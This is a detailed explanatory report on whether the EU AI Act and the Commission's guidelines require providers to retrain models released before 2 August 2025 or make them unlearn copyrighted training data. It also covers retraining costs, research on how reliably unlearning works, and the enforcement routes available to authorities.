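# Do EU Rules Force AI Companies to Retrain or Unlearn Models Released Before 2 August 2025?

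## What does the AI Act require of models released before 2 August 2025?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, images and video, some of it under copyright. Many were already on the market when Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025.

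Some people believe that the Act requires companies to change models released before 2 August 2025, either by retraining them or by making them "unlearn" some of their training data. Retraining means training a model again, in whole or in part, on changed data. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

The AI Act generally doesn't require retraining or unlearning for models released before 2 August 2025, but companies must bring these models into line with the Act by 2 August 2027. Most of what they must do by then is keep records, publish a summary and follow a policy. Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties, don't mention retraining or unlearning, and the European Commission has said that companies need not do either in certain circumstances.

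"Older model" here means any general-purpose AI model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. People sometimes call these "pre-2025" models, but that is too loose, because a model that first reached the EU market in March 2025 also gets the later deadline.

### Models, providers and the EU market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore normally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly this much compute. A model below the threshold still counts if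 it is broadly capable, and a model trained with ten times the threshold compute does not count if it can only transcribe speech.

A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model or is based in the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether by download, through an API, or inside a chatbot or phone app. Purely internal use can also count if the provider needs the model to deliver a service to others.

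The cut-off depends on when a model was first supplied in the EU. Under the Act, a model that its developer launched only in the United States in 2024 and brought to Europe in October 2025 does not count as released before 2 August 2025. If a customer outside the EU builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model reaches the EU market on the day the product does. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU.

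The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

### The three dates

Under Article 111(3), providers of models released before 2 August 2025 "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply with ..." of the Act by 2 August 2027.

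The duties have applied to all other general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them during the first year, though it said they were still binding. Its enforcement powers, which include fines, began on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, a provider that released a model in autumn 2025 already faces possible penalties, while the provider of an older model has about eight months left to comply.

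The later deadline gives providers of older general-purpose models more time to comply but does not exempt them. Under Article 111(3), these models must comply even if their providers never change them again. Article 111(2) treats high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or law enforcement, more leniently. Those already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are mostly exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. People who believe retraining is compulsory are therefore right that older models must comply, but whether those models must be retrained depends on what compliance involves.

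The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act, but these dates have not moved. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law in force since 27 July 2026, replaces paragraph 2 of Article 111 and adds a new paragraph 4, but does not change paragraph 3. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that the sentence on general-purpose models is unchanged. The amendment also keeps the provision that started Chapter V on 2 August 2025. The long postponements apply to high-risk systems, whose rules now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

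The legislators also left the duties themselves unchanged. Their only change to Chapter V is that the Commission can no longer make a code of practice generally valid by its own legal act. These codes are sets of measures that providers can adopt to show compliance.

The new paragraph 4 sets a retrofitting deadline for finished AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than for the models underlying them. Providers of AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 and generate synthetic text, sound, images or video had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the Act's rules on marking such content. Those rules do not cover the data used to train the underlying models.

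### The duties one by one

The European Commission's *Article 53* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models, three of which concern records.

The provider must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission also lists the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The documentation is for regulators, and the provider gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

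The provider must also give a separate set of documents, without waiting for a request, to companies that want to build the model into their own products. These companies need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because the Act places duties on them too. The documents must cover the tasks the model is meant for, what its acceptable-use policy allows, what inputs and outputs it handles, and what kind of data it was trained on and where that data came from. A provider can produce both sets of documents without changing the model's parameters.

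The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. An embarrassing summary might lead to a lawsuit or a change of plan, but the duty itself only requires the provider to describe the content.

The copyright policy is different because it concerns the provider's conduct. A provider must put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect opt-outs, which are reservations that rightholders make against text and data mining of their works under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. According to the guidelines, the provider must apply the policy throughout the life of each model, though it may write one policy for all of them.

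For a future model, the provider's crawlers can follow the policy by checking for opt-outs and skipping the works concerned. Applying the policy to an older model is harder. Suppose a company copied a newspaper's archive in 2023 despite an opt-out. A policy adopted in 2027 cannot undo the copying, and the model still retains whatever it learned. The best question for those who believe retraining is compulsory is whether "comply" then implies some repair to the model. The Commission addresses this question in paragraph 111 of the guidelines.

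Some administrative duties come on top. Providers must cooperate with the authorities, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The most capable models carry a heavier load. The Act speaks of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate models below that line. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the four extra duties of their providers:

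- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Testing produces a record. Incident reporting does too, but the report must also cover possible corrective measures. Cybersecurity measures apply to the model's surroundings, for example to prevent someone from stealing the model.

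Mitigation is the duty in Articles 53 and 55 that can most directly lead a provider to change the model itself. If testing shows that a model gives real help with building a weapon, the provider must address that risk, and further training is one option. Article 55 lets the provider choose the means. The European Commission asks only that the measures be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk, and that the provider maintain them for the whole life of the model.

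The 2026 amendment illustrates how wide that choice can be, though in another setting. In explaining a new ban on apps that make fake nude images, the European Parliament and Council listed possible safeguards. These included data cleaning and refusal training, which change the model, as well as input and output filters, limits on use, and abuse detection, which do not. A provider of an older model with systemic risk might well decide to train it further before August 2027 because of what the model can do, but the duty would not by itself require removing anyone's works from the training data.

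Open-source models are exempt from some requirements. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. If they are based outside the EU, they also need no representative. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research use or demands a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemptions also do not apply if the provider makes money from access to the model or if the model has systemic risk.

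The copyright policy and the training summary are required in every case because, according to the Commission, publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data or how its provider dealt with copyright. For a small open-source model from 2024, the remaining duties are therefore largely the two about training data.

### Which models count as older

Providers often update their models, so it matters whether a new version of an old model counts as the same model. The Act does not settle this, but the European Commission answers it in paragraphs 22 to 24 of the guidelines. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. Everything the same provider does to it afterwards, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after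 release. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The Commission adds that the 2027 deadline covers older models throughout this lifecycle.

Suppose a company pre-trained a model in early 2024 and released it in the EU that summer. In March 2026 it fine-tunes the model on new data and sells the result under a new name. The result legally counts as the same model, so the compliance deadline is still 2 August 2027. If the company also started a new pre-training run in late 2025 and released the resulting model in May 2026, that model counts as new. The company had to comply from the day of release, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

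If a model finished pre-training in spring 2025 but was first supplied in the EU that September, its provider does not get the later deadline. The pre-training run determines which model it is, but a model counts as older only if it was first supplied in the EU before 2 August 2025.

The European Commission accepts, in answers on its AI Act help site, that the transition period may still cover a "release" happening now, and that outsiders may need non-public details of the training to tell whether a release is a new model. It chose this broad reading "for now" because nobody has yet found a good line between changes that matter and changes that don't. The reading favours providers, since a company could train an old model on large amounts of new data in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline for all of it. Article 111(3) does not require this reading, and the Court of Justice could draw the line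 elsewhere.

The rule covers only the original provider. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That company's duties are then limited to the modification.

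## Do the Commission's guidelines rule out retraining and unlearning altogether?

No. In paragraph 111 of the guidelines, the European Commission names three situations in which providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn anything. It doesn't say what happens in other situations. How much this matters depends on whether the Act requires retraining at all. The best argument that it does starts from the copyright policy.

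### The argument from opt-outs

The argument goes like this:

1. By 2 August 2027, providers of older models must meet the Act's duties, including the duty to have a copyright policy.
2. The policy must identify and respect opt-outs.
3. According to the guidelines, the provider must apply the policy throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run.
4. A provider that pre-trained a model on opted-out works did not respect opt-outs during part of that lifecycle.
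5. The provider can't change the past, so it can comply only by retraining the model without those works or making the model unlearn them.

Much of this is right. Article 111(3) requires the "necessary steps" to comply, which could include retraining if no lesser step would achieve compliance. A provider must also follow its policy, so one that wrote an excellent policy but kept crawling sites that had opted out would be in breach.

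A duty to have a policy does not obviously include a duty to undo what happened before the policy existed. If a law required every restaurant to adopt a food hygiene policy by 2027, a restaurant that served bad fish in 2023 might owe its customers compensation under some other law, but it could adopt and follow the policy without tracing them. A defender of the argument would reply that the company still sells a model built from the opted-out works, as if the restaurant were still serving the fish. But an opt-out concerns the mining of a work, and the mining for that model ended when its training did. Whether the finished model infringes copyright is a separate question for copyright law.

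The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that providers remain responsible for collecting data lawfully under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works. This passage concerns the training summary, but it relies on recital 108 of the Act, which also covers the copyright policy. If the AI Office doesn't check individual works, it is unlikely to treat their removal as a routine part of compliance.

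The lifecycle step has a different weakness. The recitals that the European Commission cites for it concern systemic risk and cybersecurity, and the Commission itself extended the idea to copyright. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* of April 2025 said only that a provider could write one copyright policy for all its models. The requirement to apply the policy "throughout the entire lifecycle" appeared in July. Anyone who relies on that requirement is relying on the same non-binding guidelines that say when retraining is not required.

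The lifecycle rule also undermines the argument's conclusion. Under that rule, a new large pre-training run produces a new model, so retraining from scratch would not bring a company's older model into compliance. The older model would still have learned from opted-out works. If the argument were sound, the provider would have to make the older model unlearn those works, withdraw it from the EU market or perhaps obtain licences after the fact.

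So the argument probably fails as a reading of Article 53.

### Paragraph 111, clause by clause

The European Commission restates the 2027 deadline in paragraph 109. In paragraph 110, it accepts that providers of older models "may face various challenges" and promises them the AI Office's support. In paragraph 111, it says that these providers "are not required to conduct retraining or unlearning of models" if any of three conditions holds.

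One condition is that "it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past". Grammatically, "this" means retraining or unlearning, but retraining a model "for actions" is an odd phrase. The April paper explains the wording, because there the AI Office wrote of cases where "implementation of the measures for copyright compliance" was not possible for past actions. An obvious example is checking for an opt-out before copying a web page. Nobody can do that in 2027 for a crawl that ran in 2023, so on the April wording almost every older model trained on scraped data would qualify.

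Taken literally, the July wording is much narrower, because the test becomes whether the company can retrain. A company that still has its data and can rent enough chips usually can. The rest of the sentence barely changed between April and July, which suggests that the drafters meant to shorten the sentence rather than narrow the exemption. But a provider that wants to rely on this condition has to satisfy the July text.

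Another condition is that "some of the information about the training data is not available". Read literally, this is easy to meet, since the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* on training summaries that there is only limited information about where the training data of general-purpose models came from. A more sensible reading is that the missing information has to matter, because otherwise one lost log file might excuse a provider from retraining. Missing information matters, for example, when a provider can't pick out the works to remove because it doesn't know which ones it used.

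The remaining condition applies where "its retrieval would cause the provider disproportionate burden". "Its" refers to the information about the training data, so the burden is the work of recovering old records. Paragraph 111 doesn't mention the cost of retraining. None of the three conditions clearly covers a provider that has perfect records and the means to retrain, but would spend more on retraining than the model earns.

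### An exemption or a reassurance?

The paragraph might exempt some providers from a real duty, in which case a provider that meets none of the conditions has to retrain or unlearn. Or it might reassure providers who feared a duty that the Act doesn't contain.

The wording favours reading this as an exemption from a general duty. People don't normally say "you need not pay if you are under twelve" when nobody has to pay. The Commission also wants providers to justify each instance of not retraining or unlearning, which would be strange if neither was ever required.

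The context suggests the opposite. Paragraph 111 directly follows a promise of help, which would be an odd place to introduce the chapter's most expensive obligation. The April version also reads more like a reassurance. After restating that providers must take the necessary steps by August 2027, the AI Office added, "This does not require re-training or unlearning". That sentence explains what compliance involves, although the same kinds of conditions follow it.

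The treatment of newer models also suggests that retraining isn't compulsory. Companies that had trained but not released a model by 2 August 2025 don't get the 2027 deadline, and paragraph 111 doesn't cover them. If opted-out works in the training data made retraining compulsory, these companies would have faced it first, with no exemption. Yet the European Commission only asks those that expect difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they will comply, without mentioning retraining.

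Paragraph 111 is better read as reassurance than as an exemption, mainly because of the guidelines' legal status. The Commission issued them under Article 96, which provides for guidance on the "practical implementation" of the Act. It can't use them to create a duty that the legislators left out, least of all by implication. So even if paragraph 111 reads like an exemption, the underlying duty has to come from the Act. The only plausible source is the copyright policy in Article 53, and finding the duty there depends on the argument from opt-outs, with the weaknesses already described.

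Paragraph 111 is still not a guarantee. The Commission will judge each case on its facts, and no sentence in the guidelines protects a provider that doesn't meet the three conditions. Even a provider that meets them could lose its protection if the Court of Justice held that the copyright policy applies to past training, because that ruling would prevail over paragraph 111. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it says it will review them in light of such rulings.

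### How summaries changed the meaning

Most people will have met paragraph 111 through a summary, and the summaries differ from the original in ways that matter.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the April and July texts, reduces the three conditions to one, stating that retraining is "not required if not feasible". It omits the conditions about missing information and suggests that any provider able to retrain must do so. It also presents the retraining passage as part of the July text, without mentioning that most of it was already in the April paper.

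The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) kept all three conditions but wrote about the burden of retrieving "that data", where the Commission wrote about retrieving information. The two are different, because a company can have all its training files without knowing where many of them came from, or can have deleted the files but kept a good list of them.

*EU AI Act Milestone* (Fernández, 2025), a set of webinar slides for the testing and certification company Nemko, puts the passage under the heading "No forced retraining". The conditions appear only beneath the heading, and one is reworded as "Retraining is technically or practically impossible". Readers may take "practically" to include cost, but paragraph 111 doesn't include it. Someone who remembers only the heading will think that the Commission has ruled out compulsory retraining altogether.

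The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that providers of older models "must comply" by 2 August 2027 and doesn't mention retraining. A reader who knows that a model was trained on opted-out works could reasonably wonder how its provider can comply without changing it, and could mistakenly conclude that the rules require retraining or unlearning.

It is unclear who first said that the Act requires retraining, or when. Oliver Howley, a partner at the law firm Proskauer, came close to saying so around the August 2025 deadline, when he spoke to the technology news site TechRepublic about the voluntary code of practice. Under the code, providers exclude opted-out websites from their training data, which Howley called "a standard that's difficult enough going forward, let alone retroactively". The word "retroactively" implies that providers might have to clean up past training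 data, but Howley didn't say that they must retrain their models.

*EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, an article by the Danish rightholders' group Rettighedsalliancen, reports that rightholders also criticised two of the Commission's documents that summer, the code of practice and the template for training summaries. Their criticism concerns how they can enforce their copyright, not whether the Act requires retraining.

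### What a provider has to disclose

A provider that relies on paragraph 111 must disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and training summary. Under the European Commission's explanatory notice on the summary, a provider of an older model that can't supply some of the information "despite their best efforts", because it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, must state and justify the gap. The guidelines don't include this "best efforts" condition. The notice doesn't mention retraining here and treats missing information only as a gap to report, which fits the view that paragraph 111 is a reassurance.

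Suppose a large company trained a language model in 2023 and released it in the EU in early 2024. The training data came from public datasets and the company's own crawler, which ran from January to June 2023. The crawler started checking for opt-outs only in April, and the company has lost the logs for January and February.

By 2 August 2027, the company must publish a summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model. Most of the Commission's template is easy to fill in. For the amount of text, the company ticks one of three broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It names and links to each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If it doesn't know when a third party collected a dataset, it can write "not known".

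The lost logs become a problem in the section on crawled data. There the company must give the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period and the kinds of sites crawled. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, but it can produce this ranking only for March to June.

Each part of the template has a box for additional comments, and the company can explain the gap there. It might write that:

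- the list leaves out January and February 2023;
- it deleted those logs in 2024 under a routine storage rule;
- it has searched its backups and asked the contractor that ran the crawler;
- it could rebuild the list only by matching billions of stored passages against web pages.

A reader would then know what is missing, why, and what it would take to recover it. "Our records are incomplete" would not be enough, because it shows no effort to fill the gap. If the stored text still had web addresses attached, the company could easily rebuild the list and would have no good excuse for leaving it incomplete.

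In the template, the Commission also asks what the company did before training to respect opt-outs. The company would have to answer that its crawler checked for them only from April 2023. The template has no box for a decision not to retrain, so the company would have to explain that in the comments. In its copyright policy, it would add that it cannot carry out the missing checks for early 2023 and that its crawlers now follow the policy. The Commission encourages providers to share a summary of the policy if they have made the policy public, which implies that they may keep it private. Outsiders may therefore see only the training summary.

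A newspaper could look for its domain in the list. If the domain isn't there, the newspaper still won't know whether the company used its articles, but it can ask the company. The European Commission recommends that the company answer but doesn't require it to. The AI Office can check whether the company has filled in the template correctly and request corrections. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

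A small model with complete records is a harder case. Suppose a startup trained a model with about a billion parameters in 2024 and kept the data, along with the address and opt-out status of every page. It now finds that 2% of the pages had opted out. It could afford to retrain the model, which would take a few weeks. Retraining is possible, no information is missing and none needs to be retrieved, so none of the three conditions in the July wording applies.

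If paragraph 111 is an exemption from a real duty, the startup has to retrain or unlearn, while the large company that deleted its logs does not. That would reward bad record-keeping, which is another reason to doubt this reading. If the paragraph is a reassurance, the startup can keep its model, but it would have to describe truthfully how it handled opt-outs before training and follow its copyright policy from then on. Under the April wording, the startup could also have argued that it was too late to check for opt-outs because the crawl had already finished.

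The guidelines are unclear about the startup's case. The startup would be sensible to ask the AI Office well before August 2027, since the Commission has promised to support providers of older models.

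## What would retraining or unlearning involve, and does it work?

Retraining a model from scratch reliably removes the influence of unwanted data, but it costs millions of dollars for a mid-sized model and far more for the largest ones. Unlearning is much cheaper and can stop a model from repeating particular material, but researchers have often recovered the material afterward.

### Why there is no file to delete

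A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which are used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training begins with random parameters. The training program takes a batch of text, calculates how to change each parameter to make the correct next word more likely, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words.

Training on a newspaper article about a flood in Bologna makes small changes to parameters that the model also uses for Italian place names, rainfall and the style of news reports. Thousands of other articles change the same parameters. Even a provider that had recorded every change couldn't just subtract the ones from this article, because training calculated each later change from parameters that the article had already altered.

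Models memorise some passages almost word for word. But there is no clean way to find and delete even these, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers.

### Retraining and what it costs

To retrain a model fully, a provider removes the unwanted works from the dataset and repeats the whole training process from random parameters. The removed works can't have influenced the new model because it wasn't trained on them. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls full retraining the gold standard for unlearning, but says it requires too much computation to be practical for modern language models.

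The cost is fairly easy to estimate. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission gives an approximation for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when it runs at about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or three months on 2,000 chips.

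An H100 cost $2.95 an hour to rent on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the bill is about $13 million. The same assumptions give these figures for other models:

| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 69,000 | $0.2 million |
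| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $13 million |
| At the Act's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $20 million |
| Ten times the systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $205 million |

The real bill could easily be twice as high. Meta reported using 6.4 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model of almost exactly this kind. At the same price, those hours would cost about $19 million. Prices also vary by seller. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed H100s in Europe at $4.72 an hour in a price list due for an update in October 2026. At that rate, Meta's hours would cost $30 million. Waiting doesn't always make chips cheaper, either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price under one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

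These figures cover only the main training run. The provider also has to prepare the data, repeat the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant, and test the result. Preparing the data can be hard, since removing a newspaper's website from the training data doesn't remove copies of its articles that came from other sites. The new model will behave somewhat differently from the old one, partly because training involves randomness, so customers may have to retest their products.

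A provider can sometimes redo only part of the training. If the unwanted works came in during fine-tuning, it can repeat that stage without them, starting from the pre-trained model, which is usually much cheaper. If it saved copies of the model during pre-training, it can restart from the last copy made before the works appeared. But providers usually shuffle their pre-training data, so some articles from a large newspaper archive will probably have appeared near the start.

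### Three cheaper methods

**Training on separate shards.** The provider divides the data into, say, 20 parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. It answers questions by combining the answers of all 20 models. If someone later asks it to remove a document, it deletes the document from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. This takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining and gives just as strong a guarantee.

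The saving disappears quickly as the number of documents to remove grows. If the provider assigned documents to shards at random, removing *k* documents affects an expected 1 − (19/20)ᵏ of the shards. That is 5% for one document, 40% for ten and more than 99% for a hundred. Removing a newspaper's thousands of articles would mean retraining all 20 models. Sorting the data by publisher would help, but not with copies on other websites.

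The method isn't available for most older models because the provider has to divide the data before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

**Adjusting the parameters.** Most research on unlearning in language models starts from the finished model and changes it. A typical method works like this:

1. The provider collects the text that the model should forget and a sample of ordinary text whose content it should keep.
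2. It runs the text to be forgotten through the training program but reverses the shifts, so that the correct next word becomes less likely.
3. At the same time, it trains normally on the ordinary text, to stop the model from getting worse at everything else.
4. It stops when the model fails questions about the forgotten text but still does well on other tests.

The program adjusts the model to minimise λ × (error on the ordinary text) − (error on the text to be forgotten), where λ sets how much weight the provider gives to preserving the model's other abilities. If λ is too low, the model deteriorates, and if it is too high, the model forgets little.

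This takes very little computing. Processing 100 million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 29 chip-hours and cost less than $100. Even with hundreds of attempts, the chip time would cost a tiny fraction of what retraining does, and most of the expense would be staff time and testing.

**Filtering the outputs.** The provider can also put a filter between the model and the user. The filter might compare each answer with a database of protected articles and block close matches. This is often the quickest fix, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. The provider also has to keep the protected articles, or something derived from them, so that the filter can recognise them. A filter doesn't work for an open model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without it.

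### Removing data is different from suppressing outputs

Retraining and sharding remove the influence of data on a model, while filters only suppress outputs. Bogen and colleagues also class most methods that adjust a generative AI model's parameters as suppression, because these methods make some outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the information has gone.

The group argues that neither suppression nor removal delivers what lawmakers and courts often expect of unlearning. Suppression can leave the data's influence in place, so it won't satisfy a law that requires removal. Removal doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar material. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings but did include people's own photographs,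 including some from Disney World. The model still produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

A developer could also remove holiday photographs, cartoon mice and people in costume, but that would discard much that nobody had objected to.

One reply, which Bogen and colleagues accept, is that the law rarely demands perfection. They suggest that regulators might ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and they think that many people who call for unlearning mainly care about outputs. A good filter may satisfy a newspaper that objects to a chatbot reciting its articles, but it won't satisfy one that opted out because it didn't want anyone to train on its articles at all.

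Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even if unlearning worked perfectly, so that the altered model's outputs matched those of a model retrained without the data, the developer would still have made unlawful copies during training. If they are right, neither unlearning nor retraining can repair a past breach of copyright.

### How well does unlearning work?

Ideally, researchers would compare the altered model with one that never learned from the data. The TOFU test does this on a small scale, using 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model trained without those authors. To get the comparison model for a commercial system, the provider would have to pay for the full retraining that it hoped to avoid by unlearning.

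Testers therefore mostly ask the model questions and see whether it still answers correctly, which can make unlearning look more effective than it is. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of methods of the kind described above, which try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the material to be forgotten came from news articles and books. After unlearning, the models retained 21% of it on average. When the researchers rounded the parameters to 4 bits each, a routine way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that they often rounded to the same values as before.

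Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked models to correct their own answers and questioned them during longer dialogues. Knowledge that had seemed to be gone when models were asked single questions often came back. Stronger unlearning held up better, but often because the model had become rigid in its behaviour rather than because the knowledge had disappeared.

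Further training can also undo unlearning. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a model unlearn information about biological hazards, then recovered the dangerous abilities by training it on harmless, unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces such failures to syntax, meaning that the form of the new text matters as well as its subject. A provider that makes a model unlearn a newspaper's articles in January and fine-tunes it for a customer in March could unintentionally bring some of them back.

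Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first made a model unlearn something by the usual methods. They then added random noise to the parameters of a copy and trained it to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy learned what the unlearned model could still do, but much less of what had only been suppressed. In tests with small models, such as removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the computing that retraining would have needed.

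This is good evidence that unlearning can do more than suppress what a model has learned. But removing a skill from a small model is easier to define than removing one publisher's articles from a large one, and the method loses most of unlearning's cost advantage. If the same ratio held for the 70-billion-parameter model, it would cost about $8–10 million instead of $13 million. Researchers are still looking for cheaper ways to get the same resistance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) focuses on minor components of a model's internal representations.

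The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. A second survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion and adds that testing the model alone can't show that information has been removed from the whole product. A chatbot may also draw on a search index or a stored memory of earlier conversations, which the provider would have to clean separately.

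### When can a provider say that it isn't possible?

A provider that wants to rely on the words "not possible" in paragraph 111 for an older model should say whether it means retraining or unlearning, because the two claims require different evidence.

Retraining is usually possible if the training data survive and the provider can tell which works to remove. The provider may find $13 million unreasonable, and for a model that earns little it probably is, but retraining would still be possible. For the startup with a billion-parameter model and complete records, the chips might cost about $200,000. A provider that has deleted its data could train another model on newly collected text, but it couldn't repeat the original training with the unwanted works removed.

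Almost any provider can carry out unlearning in the weak sense of running one of the cheap methods, which require the works to be unlearned and some ordinary text but not the original dataset. In the strict sense, unlearning requires the model to behave afterwards as if it had never been trained on the works. A provider could honestly say that it knows of no affordable way to achieve and prove this. That claim would be more convincing if the provider named the methods it had tried and reported how much of the material testers could still recover, including after rounding the model's weights and after further training, and how much worse the model became at other tasks.

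## Can EU authorities or courts still force a change to an older model?

EU authorities and courts can still force a change to an older model, but only for one company or one model at a time. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk or take a model off the market. Data protection authorities can order a company to erase personal data that it processed unlawfully, and sometimes to erase the model too. Courts can forbid a company to keep copies of protected works inside a model.

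| Route | Legal basis | Who decides | What triggers it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Articles 91–93 and 101 | The Commission, through the AI Office | A breach of a provider's duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | One provider or model |
| Data protection | Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation | National data protection authorities | Unlawful processing of personal data | One company's processing |
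| Copyright | National laws based on EU directives | National courts | A rightholder's lawsuit | The works and models in the lawsuit |
| Questions of EU law | Article 267 of the EU's founding treaty | The Court of Justice of the European Union | A question from a national court | Courts in every member state must follow the answer |

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the European Commission's powers over providers.

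The mildest power is to ask for documents and information. The AI Office can test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers aren't enough to judge whether a provider complies or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. For such a test, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the source code, the model's parameters and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

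Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with its duties, such as publishing a training summary;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that ignores a Commission request, gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as for breaching its duties. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

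A mitigation request under Article 93 could lead to further training, although the article doesn't mention retraining or unlearning. If testers could get instructions for a nerve agent despite the provider's filters, training the model to refuse might be the only way to keep the model on the market. For an open model, the provider would probably have to start with training, and copies already downloaded would not change.

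To make a provider remove opted-out works, the Commission would have to rely on its power to enforce Article 53 instead. That power doesn't expand the duties in Article 53, so the Commission would first need the argument from opt-outs to succeed.

Withdrawal is a stronger power because the Commission can request it without showing a systemic risk. In principle, the Commission could restrict a model whose provider refused to publish a summary of its training data. The provider could end that dispute by publishing the summary, which costs far less than retraining.

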